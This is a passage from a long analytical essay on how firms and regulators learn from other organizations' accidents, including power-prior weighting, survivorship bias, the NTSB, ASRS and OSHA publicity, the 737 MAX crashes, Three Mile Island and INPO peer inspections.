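rate = (1 + 2w) / (2,000 + 1,000w)

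The estimate is 0.0005 at w = 0, 0.0008 at w = 0.5 and 0.001 at w = 1, so full dismissal (w = 0) halves it compared with w = 1.

The weight on a rival's data stops at 1 because counting outside data more heavily than one's own generally makes no sense, according to *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*. A firm with several rivals can give each a separate weight, as *From priors to performance* (2026) describes for sets of historical data. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) also covers methods that estimate these weights together.

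The choice of w can change whether the firm should buy a safeguard. If an accident does $10 million of harm, the firm makes 1,000 runs a year and a new safeguard would halve its risk, the safeguard prevents an average of $2.5 million of harm a year at w = 0, $4 million at w = 0.5 and $5 million at w = 1. At a price of $3 million a year, a firm that dismisses the rival's record will turn the safeguard down, though any weight above about 0.14 would justify buying it. At $6 million a year, the firm should turn it down even if the rival's accidents are fully relevant, and its managers can say that it costs too much without calling the accidents irrelevant.

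The weight applies to the rival's uneventful runs as well as its accidents. A firm that ignores the two accidents but counts the other 998 runs will estimate its own accident rate at about 0.0003, which is lower than its estimate would be without any data from the rival. Ignoring the accidents is justified only if the firm has a specific reason to think that neither could have happened to it.

### What should set the weight

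The main criticism of the power prior is that w is hard to choose. The two firms' records can't settle that choice here, even though one firm has had no accidents and its rival has had two. If the firms ran the same risk and had two accidents between them, there would be a one in four chance that both accidents happened at the rival.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions of the new data:

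w = d / (2ND + d)

Here d is the number of unknown quantities in the model, which is one if the only unknown is the accident rate. N is the number of outside observations, in this case the rival's runs. D measures how far the rival's true odds differ from the firm's on each run. For rare accidents it is close to:

D = r ln(r/f) − r + f

where r is the rival's true rate and f is the firm's. If the rival's true rate is 2 per 1,000 and the firm's is 1 per 1,000, D is about 0.00039 and w is about 0.56. The formula relies on approximations that work best with plenty of data, so with two accidents it gives only a rough guide.

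The weight should fall as the rival's record grows. Suppose the same rival has had 200 accidents in 100,000 runs. At full weight, the rival's record would far outweigh everything else, and the firm would estimate its own rate at about 0.002, twice the true figure. The formula gives a weight of about 0.013, so the record counts as roughly 1,280 runs and the estimate is 0.0011. With these two rates, the rival's record counts as at most about 1,300 of the firm's own runs, however long it gets.

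This is circular because D depends on the firm's true accident rate, which the firm is trying to estimate. But Reznik shows that a weight twice the best one makes predictions only slightly worse, so a rough guess at D is enough.

Engineers can make that guess by looking at how accidents happen. A rival's accident rate is the sum of the rates of all the sequences of events that end in an accident there. A difference between the two firms changes this sum only if it changes how likely one of those sequences is to reach its end. If it affects none of them, the two rates are equal, D is zero and w is 1. So a difference that a firm cites in its favour lowers w only if it would have interrupted the sequence that led to the accident.

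A difference that protects the firm lowers w more if it would have stopped more of the rival's accidents. If it would have stopped half of them, the firm's accident rate is half the rival's and w is 0.56, as above. If it would have stopped nine in ten, w is about 0.15. A difference can also leave the firm worse off, for example if the rival has a barrier that the firm lacks. The rival's record is then still a poor match, but the firm should raise its estimate of its own accident rate.

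### Two solvent plants

Two hypothetical plants pump solvent from road tankers into storage tanks. At the first, a level gauge stuck during a delivery. The operator trusted the gauge and left the pump running. The tank overflowed, and the vapour drifted to a generator and caught fire. Managers at the second plant read the accident report and point out two differences.

The managers' tanks are half the size of their rival's. This difference gives them no reason to expect fewer accidents, because a smaller tank overflows sooner if the pump keeps running. They could expect less damage from each accident, because the fire might be smaller.

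Their tanks also have a separate switch that stops the pump when the liquid nears the top, whatever the gauge shows. This difference passes because the switch would have prevented the overflow. If the switch fails one time in ten, and overflows caused both accidents in the first plant's 1,000 deliveries, w is about 0.15. If nobody has tested the switch since the plant opened, the managers don't know whether the difference counts.

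A plant that is sure the switch works nine times in ten can improve on a low weight by keeping all 1,000 of the other plant's deliveries and counting each accident there as a tenth of an accident. This gives 1.2 accidents in 3,000 runs, or 0.0004, compared with 0.0006 using a weight of 0.15. The power prior is cruder because it allows for a difference between the records but doesn't use what the plant knows about the direction of that difference.

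A better gauge would also pass the test for this accident, but unlike the switch, it would not prevent an overflow if the operator opened the wrong valve. The sea defences that TEPCO's reviewers cited after the Blayais flood were like the better gauge because they could block at most one route to the accident.

Differences between two firms also don't make an accident less relevant if the events that led to it ran through something both firms share. For example, two AI developers that depend on the same supplier could both suffer from a weakness in the supplier's systems, however different their own systems are. People skip this test when they engage in distancing through differencing.

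### Causes drawn from a single event

To apply the test, a firm has to know what sequence led to the accident, and it can rarely learn that from a single event. In the invented fire, investigators might find that the operator was new, the gauge was old, the delivery was late and someone had muted an alarm. The accident might have required any one of these four conditions or any combination of them, which leaves 15 possible explanations.

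Which cause a report emphasizes can depend on what kind of explanation the investigators prefer. The historian of science Peter Galison finds that aviation accident reports tend both to single out one critical action at a particular place and to trace causes far beyond it. A report on the solvent fire that followed the first tendency would end with the operator who left the pump on, while one that followed the second might go back to the company's hiring policy. A firm that reads only the first report might conclude that its experienced operators make it safe.

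Records of ordinary deliveries can help narrow the list of possible causes. *Investigating safety incidents*, an editorial on health care, calls for more epidemiology, which looks for causes by comparing many cases with and without harm. If a third of all deliveries arrive late without harm, lateness is a less likely cause. But the firm that had the accident holds those records, and its rivals usually see only the report.

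*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) distinguishes between whether an organization's members agree on how to interpret a rare event and whether their interpretation is right. Agreement lets people act together. But if everyone at a plant blames an accident on a careless operator when the problem was a gauge, they may retrain the operators and leave the gauge as it is.

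March and colleagues assess two strategies for learning more from so few events. One is to experience the event more richly by studying it from more angles, as Cook and Woods did after the clean-room fire. However, studying one accident more closely also adds to the list of possible causes. The other strategy is to simulate experience. The second solvent plant could fill a tank with water, hold the gauge still and see whether the switch stops the pump. But simulations depend on their assumptions. TEPCO's staff could have rehearsed a 30-minute loss of power perfectly and still been unprepared for Fukushima.

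While the cause of an accident remains uncertain, a firm should give the most weight to differences that would have prevented it under every plausible explanation. A working cut-off switch would have prevented the overflow whichever of the four conditions contributed to it, while an experienced operator would have helped only if inexperience was part of the cause.

### Seeing mostly survivors

Firms also learn from rivals that seem to be doing well, and this can mislead them even when they observe those rivals accurately. Jerker Denrell's 2003 paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* explains why. Many organizations fail and can no longer be observed, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Risky practices can therefore look beneficial among the survivors even if they don't affect average performance across all firms.

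In a hypothetical group of 200 similar firms, half shut down for a week each year to inspect their equipment and half skip the shutdown to save money. Every firm that inspects earns $10 million. Of the 100 that don't, 80 earn $12.5 million and 20 have an accident, earn nothing and close.

| | Firms that skip the inspection | Firms that inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that have an accident and close | 20 | 0 |
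| Average profit, all firms | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average profit, surviving firms | $12.5 million | $10 million |
| Accidents at surviving firms | 0 | 0 |

Skipping the inspection brings no gain on average and causes 20 accidents. But a manager who looks only at the survivors will see that firms without inspections earn more and have equally clean safety records. Using the weighted method on the survivors would make things worse, because it would add 180 clean records to the estimate and leave out all 20 accidents.

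Public investigations reduce this problem, because an accident stays on record after the firm is gone. They do not entirely remove it, because people also judge the same behaviour differently depending on how it turned out. Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary if it ends well and reckless if it ends badly. Long survival is also an unreliable guide to skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that in a simple model, the average skill of survivors of repeated selection can rise at first and later fall.

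The problem also affects what banks learn from other banks' near-failures. Managers of collapsed banks may have tried the same remedies as managers of banks that recovered, but few people ask them. A bank that copies the survivors' remedies could be copying something that made no difference, or a gamble that happened to work.

Experiments suggest that people find it hard to correct for missing failures even when they know that failures are missing. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants decided whether to invest in projects after seeing results only from projects that earlier investors had chosen. A project succeeded if three random numbers from 1 to 10 added up to at least 22, and each investor saw only one of the three.

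About 16.5 percent of all possible projects would succeed under this rule. If earlier investors went ahead only when they saw an 8 or higher, about 36 percent of the projects on record would have succeeded. The experimenters told participants exactly how the records arose, so in principle participants could have corrected for this selection. Most did not correct for it fully, and they invested too optimistically.

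The participants were playing an investment game, and safety engineers might do better in their own field. Barron and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when people could recognize the features that had led the earlier investor to go ahead, which suggests a remedy. A firm that wants to copy a rival's lighter inspection schedule should find out why the rival chose it. If the rival inspects every second year because its pipes are new, the same schedule may not be safe for a firm with old pipes.

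## Outside investigators and regulators in aviation and rail

A firm rarely gets to examine the wreckage from a rival's accident, question the rival's staff or see its records of ordinary operations. Accident investigators can do all three, and regulators can order changes at firms that would rather dismiss the accident. The best evidence that investigators and regulators matter comes from American railroads.

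### Four pathways

In their railroad study, Dahlin and Baum describe four pathways by which accidents can make a railroad safer:

- It analyses its own accidents.
- It imitates what other railroads did after theirs.
- It adopts recommendations from an outside agency that has worked out why a particular accident happened.
- It complies with rules that a regulator made after finding a pattern across many accidents.

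Regulators can find patterns that no single firm could see, as Dahlin explains in Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think*. If thirty railroads each have one derailment caused by the same make of axle, each may blame bad luck. A regulator that receives all thirty reports is much more likely to notice that the derailments involved the same make of axle.

Railroads learned more from each other's accidents than from their own, and much of what they learned from each other's came from recommendations and rules. They also learned more from outside agencies' recommendations than from the agencies' analyses. That makes sense, because an investigator who sends a railroad a recommendation has already explained the accident and decided that it concerns that railroad. The railroad still has to act on the lesson and remember it, but it can't so easily dismiss the accident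 as someone else's problem.

The evidence for the role of third parties is a test of mediation, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. In its simplest form, the test uses two equations:

M = m + uO

R = r − sO − vM

Here O is the number of accidents at other railroads, M is the number of recommendations and rules, and R is the railroad's own accident rate. The constants m and r are the starting levels of M and R. Each accident elsewhere produces u recommendations or rules, and each of those lowers the railroad's accident rate by v. An accident elsewhere also lowers the rate directly by s, for example through imitation. One more accident elsewhere therefore lowers the rate by s + uv in total, where uv is the part that passes through third parties.

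Suppose every ten accidents elsewhere lead to two recommendations (u = 0.2). Suppose also that each recommendation lowers the railroad's accident rate by 0.05 (v), and that each accident elsewhere lowers it by another 0.002 (s) apart from any recommendation. One more accident elsewhere then lowers the rate by 0.012, of which 0.010 comes through recommendations. A researcher would conclude that third parties account for five sixths of the learning.

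The test assumes that nothing else affects both the recommendations and the accident rate, which is doubtful here. A spectacular wreck attracts investigators, but it also frightens managers at other railroads into taking more care, and the effect of that care would appear in the equations as an effect of the recommendations. Congress also deregulated the railroads in 1980, which left them with more money to spend on track. That spending could have lowered accident rates while recommendations accumulated for unrelated reasons.

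Imitation is also harder to measure than the other pathways, so it tends to look weaker than it is. Agencies publish their recommendations, but nobody keeps a list of the practices that one railroad copies from another.

Even if the estimates are right, the agencies may not have discovered the lessons themselves. Dahlin says regulators learn from the best companies in an industry, so a recommendation may begin as one railroad's solution, which an agency then passes on to the others.

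Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, studied large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011. They found that how quickly airlines learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies monitored them, and concluded that these bodies were a major driver of improvement. The worldwide sample makes it possible to compare regulators, which the railroad data do not allow because American railroads all had the same federal regulator.

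Countries with strong regulators also tend to be rich, and their airlines can afford newer aircraft and more training. Wealth would explain a low accident rate more easily than it would explain fast improvement after failures, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. But governments often strengthen a regulator after a run of accidents, when the accident rate would probably fall anyway.

### From a crash to a binding order

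In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Brazil to France. Finding the fuselage took two years and about $40 million, according to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026). Ice had disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. Aviation authorities then required airline pilots around the world to train for stalls at high altitude, so even airlines that had never owned an Airbus ended up with better-trained pilots, without having to decide whether the crash concerned them. Airbus replaced the speed sensors on all its A330s and A340s, and other manufacturers tested their own in ice.

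The process starts with investigators who do not regulate the industry. In the United States, Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident and significant rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents. The NTSB determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it does not set operating standards or certify anyone. This independence matters because a regulator's own rules or inspections may have contributed to the accident.

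The NTSB also invites the organizations involved, including labour unions, to take part in its investigations. These parties know the equipment and the work, though they have an interest in the result. Chapman (2022), testifying for the NTSB, says the board has criticized the federal rail regulator for investigating accidents without such a process.

Investigators also need some separation from the courts. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, played down warnings partly because it feared a lawsuit. American law bars the NTSB's conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though it allows the facts that investigators collect. A company can therefore help investigators explain its accident with less fear that their conclusions will be used against it in court.

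The NTSB then publishes its findings. According to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, it adopted more than 1,200 reports that year but issued only a little over 130 new recommendations. Most accidents probably have causes investigators already know about.

The NTSB investigated a crash in which part of the mechanism that adjusts an aircraft's tail came unscrewed in flight. The aircraft dived into the water, killing all ten people on board. The investigators also found maintenance practices and documents that could let serious assembly errors go unnoticed. They sent recommendations to the American and Canadian regulators and to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. About three years later, in April 2026, the board closed three of these recommendations because the manufacturer had done enough, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

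The NTSB tracks every recommendation from the day it is issued, and only a board vote can close one. Open recommendations therefore stay on record after the public has lost interest. By early 2007, organizations had implemented 82 percent of more than 12,100 recommendations, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007).

Investigators' recommendations are not binding, so the regulator decides whether to require changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can do so by issuing an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to inspect or repair an aircraft, or change how they fly it, by a deadline.

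The system works less well where investigators never finish their investigations. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has published a step-by-step guide to the international rules on investigations, in the hope that more countries will complete theirs. It has also created a central collection of recommendations from accident reports. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* puts the 2025 accident rate at 1.32 per million flights, but says IATA was worried about delayed investigations holding back further improvement.

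### When the regulator does not act

The NTSB investigates both airline and railroad accidents in the United States, but the railroad regulator has adopted few of its recommendations. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), of the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, found that the Federal Railroad Administration had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations the NTSB sent it from 2015 to 2024, the lowest rate of any agency in the Department of Transportation. That count excludes work in progress. The agency says it is acting or plans to act on more than 70 percent of its 102 open recommendations, some of which date back to 1998.

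In 1980 a train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in Muldraugh, Kentucky, partly because the rail had worn down. The NTSB asked for a limit on how much a rail can wear before a railroad must replace it. A 1998 study sponsored by the regulator found that such limits would improve safety, but the regulator did not set any. In 2021 a passenger train derailed on worn rail in Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. The NTSB concluded that the limits it had recommended in the 1980s would have required the rail's owner, BNSF, to replace it. The NTSB repeated the recommendation in 2023.

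Automatic train control, which brakes a train if its crew misses a signal or drives too fast, took even longer. The NTSB first recommended studying it in 1970, after a head-on collision. Congress required it in 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a stop signal in California and 25 people died. The railroads' trade association sued over the rule and lobbied for more time. Congress postponed the 2015 deadline, and railroads finished the work in 2020. By the NTSB's count, the technology could have prevented 154 accidents that killed more than 300 people over those five decades.

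The trade association blames the delay on the complexity of the technology. Cost is a more serious objection. The 300 deaths come to about six a year, and in 2010 the rail regulator estimated that train control would cost roughly twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. According to its *Status Definitions*, the NTSB does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. A regulator may be right to reject some of them, so a low adoption rate alone does not show that it is ignoring lessons. Cost is a weaker excuse for not regulating rail wear after the regulator's own study supported limits.

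Recommendations may still have helped railroads learn, as Dahlin and Baum found, despite this record. The NTSB sends each recommendation to whichever organization can best act on it, public or private, according to its *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*. Railroads can adopt recommendations that the regulator ignores, and BNSF needed no rule to replace its worn rail. Dahlin and Baum's data also end in 2001, well before the period in which the regulator implemented five of 81 recommendations.

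### Confidential reports

Investigators usually arrive after an accident, even if there was an earlier warning they could have used. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the ground in the same place after misunderstanding their clearance in the same way. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

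The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, gives pilots, controllers and others a way to share safety incidents across the industry. The FAA funds it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The reports are confidential, although LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) calls them anonymous. People give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions, and NASA removes the names before it shares the reports.

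People who report also get some legal protection. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence for punishing the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about the violation another way, it will still waive a fine or suspension as long as the person reported it to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

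This changes the choice a pilot faces. Let S be the length of a suspension and q the chance that the FAA finds out about the mistake without a report. The expected suspension is:

| | Pilot stays silent | Pilot reports |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | qS | S |
| Protection | qS | 0 |

If the suspension is 60 days and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, a pilot who stays silent loses six days on average. A pilot who reports loses 60 days without protection and none with it. Protection therefore gives the pilot a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one.

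The same incentive biases which mistakes get reported. Protection matters most when a mistake is likely to be discovered anyway, so a pilot has more reason to report a wrong altitude that a controller probably saw than a mistake nobody noticed. The reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but their number is a poor guide to how common it is.

NASA also runs a version for railroads. Its aviation programme has inspired similar ones in more than a dozen countries, according to Kelley (2025), and federal agencies argue that the rail programme could bring similar benefits. Nobody knows how many accidents the aviation programme has prevented, because all American airlines got it at the same time, leaving no comparison group. There is still a need for it. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger, and a large collection of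 reports can show that such events keep happening.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Regulators can also influence firms by publicizing violations at neighbouring workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used the cutoff to study how other firms reacted. A workplace with a $39,000 fine is probably much like one with a $41,000 fine, except that OSHA is less likely to publicize its fine. If the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff later have fewer violations than the neighbours of those just below it, publicity is the likely reason.

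OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. It also lowered violations by 0.40 per inspection at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, as Johnson reports in the study's appendix. If the press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release was:

0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

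This is a 73 percent fall from the average of 2.3. The effect shrank to about 36 percent for all workplaces within ten kilometres and about 30 percent for those within fifty. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to have the same effect as one press release.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 20 percent to an impossible fall of more than 100 percent. The figures for injuries are even harder to take literally. In Johnson's 2017 working paper, crossing the cutoff was associated with 47 percent fewer inspections prompted by deaths or serious injuries nearby. Since crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only about a quarter, each release would have had to prevent more serious accidents than there were. Publicity probably made workplaces safer, but by less than these estimates.

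If managers at the other firms had learned from a press release, and were not only trying to avoid punishment, they should have first corrected the particular hazards it described. Violations of the rules named in the release fell by about 25 percent, and other violations by about 15 percent. The larger drop may reflect some learning, but the figures are too imprecise to show that the difference is real.

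The evidence on unions points to deterrence. Within ten kilometres, press releases had a large effect in areas where more of the inspected workplaces had unions, and practically none where few did. A guardrail prevents falls with or without a union, so managers who had simply learned about a hazard should have responded in both kinds of area. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly demands from their workers. Unions might also spread news of a hazard, but that would hardly explain the lack of improvement elsewhere.

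Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubts that publicity about one large fine has a lasting effect, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Johnson's estimates suggest that the effect lasts for at least three years, with no sign of fading. The estimates do not show whether firms would still respond if press releases became so common that nobody read them.

Some of what Dahlin and Baum attribute to learning through third parties could also be deterrence, since a railroad that sees investigators criticize a rival may want to avoid the same criticism. Deterrence can save lives, but it is risky for an agency that depends on voluntary reports. OSHA's inspectors had found the violations themselves, so the agency lost no information by publicizing them. NASA learns of many near misses only because somebody chose to report them, and fewer people would report them if they expected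 a press release.

### Between the two 737 MAX crashes

Aviation's system failed badly in the winter of 2018–19. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

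The first response came quickly. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive with instructions for pilots on how to recover if the aircraft wrongly pushed its nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS, an omission the House Transportation Committee discusses in its final report on the MAX.

In December the FAA estimated that if nobody corrected the flaw, a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). But the MAX kept flying while Boeing reworked the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same system pushed its nose down, killing another 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

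The estimate of fifteen crashes covers decades and thousands of aircraft, so it is a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than the total suggests. If each aircraft flies for 25 years, the estimate implies about one fatal accident per 7,800 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 were in service during the four and a half months between the crashes, or about 110 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1.4 percent. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress that the agency had thought the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America.

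The estimate depended heavily on how the FAA expected pilots to respond. The agency assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the number of accidents is proportional to the share of crews that fail, the chance of a crash between October and March rises from 1.4 percent to about 13 percent if one crew in ten fails instead of one in 100, and to about 50 percent if one in two fails.

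Little evidence supported such confidence. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. Neither crew had seen the directive, so later crews should have done better, but two known cases could not show how much better. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Boeing had not told the FAA about this. The Ethiopian crew had the directive and at first followed its main instruction, switching off the motor that moved the tail. They then could not move the tail by hand.

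Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, accused the FAA of gambling with passengers' lives, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. The FAA may also have found the risk easier to accept because it had certified the MAX itself, so grounding the aircraft would have meant admitting a serious mistake. It also had little reason to doubt its methods, given its record. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), testimony given two months after the second crash, noted that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94 percent since 1997. These are possible motives, but an honest overestimate of what pilots could do would also explain the decision to let the MAX keep flying.

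The independent investigation was too slow to correct the error. Indonesia's investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019, seven months after the second crash. The House committee first made the FAA's estimate public that December. Until then, airlines and foreign regulators could not question the assumption about pilots.

Most airlines relied on the FAA's judgment, which they usually have good reason to do. But when many firms rely on one regulator to interpret an accident, they all make the same mistake if that regulator is wrong. The day after the second 737 MAX crash, China's regulator grounded its airlines' MAXs without waiting for the FAA. Europe and many other countries followed before the United States did.

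## Industry bodies in nuclear power and chemicals

Firms can also police each other. In both the American nuclear and chemical industries, companies set up shared safety programmes after a disaster at one company hurt the rest. The nuclear companies inspected one another's plants and penalized poor performers, while the chemical companies at first trusted each member to report its own progress.

### The valve at Davis-Besse

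On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water at high pressure so that it doesn't boil. As water escaped, the pressure fell and emergency pumps automatically started replacing the lost water. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the pressurizer, so its gauge showed a rising level. Operators had learned never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water even though the reactor needed it. After about 20 minutes they realized what had happened and closed a second valve behind the first. The reactor had been running at only about 9 percent of full power and was not damaged.

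The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and was nearly identical, according to Devanney's *A Little Background*. On 28 March 1979 its relief valve also stuck open, and its operators made the same mistake. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) notes that their instruments showed the position of the valve's switch but not of the valve itself. This time the reactor was close to full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. About half the core melted.

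Babcock & Wilcox had not passed the warning from Davis-Besse on to its customers. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, proposed telling customers when to leave the emergency pumps running. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done what their training required. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, wrote that the plant had been lucky and that the same mistake under other conditions could cause a very serious accident. Other staff worried that following Dunn's instructions might overfill the system, and nobody settled the question. The operators at Three Mile Island had received no new instructions when the valve stuck there thirteen months after Dunn's memo.

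The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found the same pattern at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. People raised important safety issues and sometimes studied them, but did not reach a decision on them or tell the operators who most needed to know.

Engineers at the supplier noticed the event, saw that it concerned other plants and explained it correctly, but the company did not act. The owner of Three Mile Island never received the lesson, so it could not have dismissed it, and distancing through differencing does not explain this failure. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later watched the news from Pennsylvania and guessed that a relief valve had stuck. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan recalls that he could not believe the other plant did not know.

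*Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002) describes an industry that expected its plants simply to run once engineers had built and debugged them. Plants paid little attention to minor problems elsewhere unless those problems affected production, and it probably would not have occurred to many of them to ask about them.

Dunn's memo described the danger precisely before the accident, so it is better evidence than most warnings found in hindsight. However, other memos that were just as urgent may have warned of accidents that never happened.

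### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

In December 1979 the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body with a board made up mainly of their chief executives. The fullest public description of its methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered in 2011 whether the oil industry should copy them.

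At that time INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator, and they avoided checklists because they did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

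INPO then rated each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, at a conference, its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and read out every site's rating. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. The chief executive of a plant rated 4 had to explain the rating to the others immediately. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, in front of all the attendees, INPO congratulated only the plants rated 1.

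The ratings also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Utilities insure their nuclear property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged less for plants with good ratings. It could look at the ratings in INPO's office but not take copies. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

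The NRC backed up INPO with its own inspections and the power to close a plant. INPO kept its ratings from the public but met the regulator four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

INPO also collects reports of events from the plants and circulates the lessons without naming the plant involved. This function was missing in 1977. Because plants may not act on the reports they receive, INPO turns the most important lessons into recommendations and treats them as standards, so the next inspection team can check whether a plant has adopted them. In terms of the five steps of learning described earlier, the reports help plants notice events elsewhere, and the inspections put pressure on them to act.

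Written reports leave a lot out. Carroll found that entries in the industry's databases nearly always named a contact, and describes the entries as advertisements for knowledge that people then had to get by phoning or visiting the other plant. The loaned inspectors also bring some of this knowledge home after seeing how other plants solve problems. Millstone, a plant in Connecticut, withdrew from industry activities in the 1980s to save money, which Carroll treats as an early sign of its later troubles.

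INPO still works in much the same way, by its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It has about 375 staff and expected to borrow 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. It now monitors plants' data continuously, and since 2021 the size of some inspection teams has depended on the plant's performance. INPO reports that its recommendations reversed bad trends in engineering in 2014 and in reactor operations a few years later. But it issues such recommendations after a period of unusually poor performance, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

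### Why the utilities submitted to it

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, takes its title from a remark by the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The chairman called each licensee "a hostage of each other licensee" because a serious accident at any American plant would hurt all the others. Even a well-run utility could lose its business through another company's carelessness. Rees argues that this shared danger persuaded independent companies to accept common standards and to put pressure on companies that fell short.

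The utilities also shared liability for accidents. By 2010, federal law made each plant responsible for the first $300 million of damage to others and the whole industry responsible for more than $10 billion beyond that, according to Oil and Gas Investor's *Oil Spill Liability Solution*. The Three Mile Island accident probably contributed more to the creation of INPO than this arrangement did, although the magazine credits the arrangement. The utilities had shared liability in some form since 1975 but founded INPO only after the accident.

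Being hostages explains why utilities would want each other to be safe. It does not explain why any one of them would pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs a utility k a year and lowers its yearly chance of an accident by x. An accident costs the utility H and costs each of the other N − 1 utilities S. The industry as a whole gains from the safeguard if:

x(H + (N − 1)S) > k

But the utility gains only if xH > k. Suppose there are 26 utilities, and an accident at one would cost its owner $1 billion (H) and each of the others $200 million (S). A safeguard costs $3 million a year (k) and cuts the annual chance of an accident at one utility by one in 1,000 (x). It saves the industry an average of $6 million a year, but only $1 million of that goes to the utility that pays for it. A utility that considers only its own finances will therefore not buy the safeguard, however well it understands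 the lesson of another company's accident.

A penalty can close the gap. If inspectors notice a missing safeguard with probability q and its absence then costs the utility F in higher premiums or lost reputation, the owner will buy the safeguard if:

xH + qF > k

In this example, if inspectors catch four out of five missing safeguards, F has to be more than $2.5 million a year. INPO's inspections raised q, and its ratings and their effect on insurance raised F.

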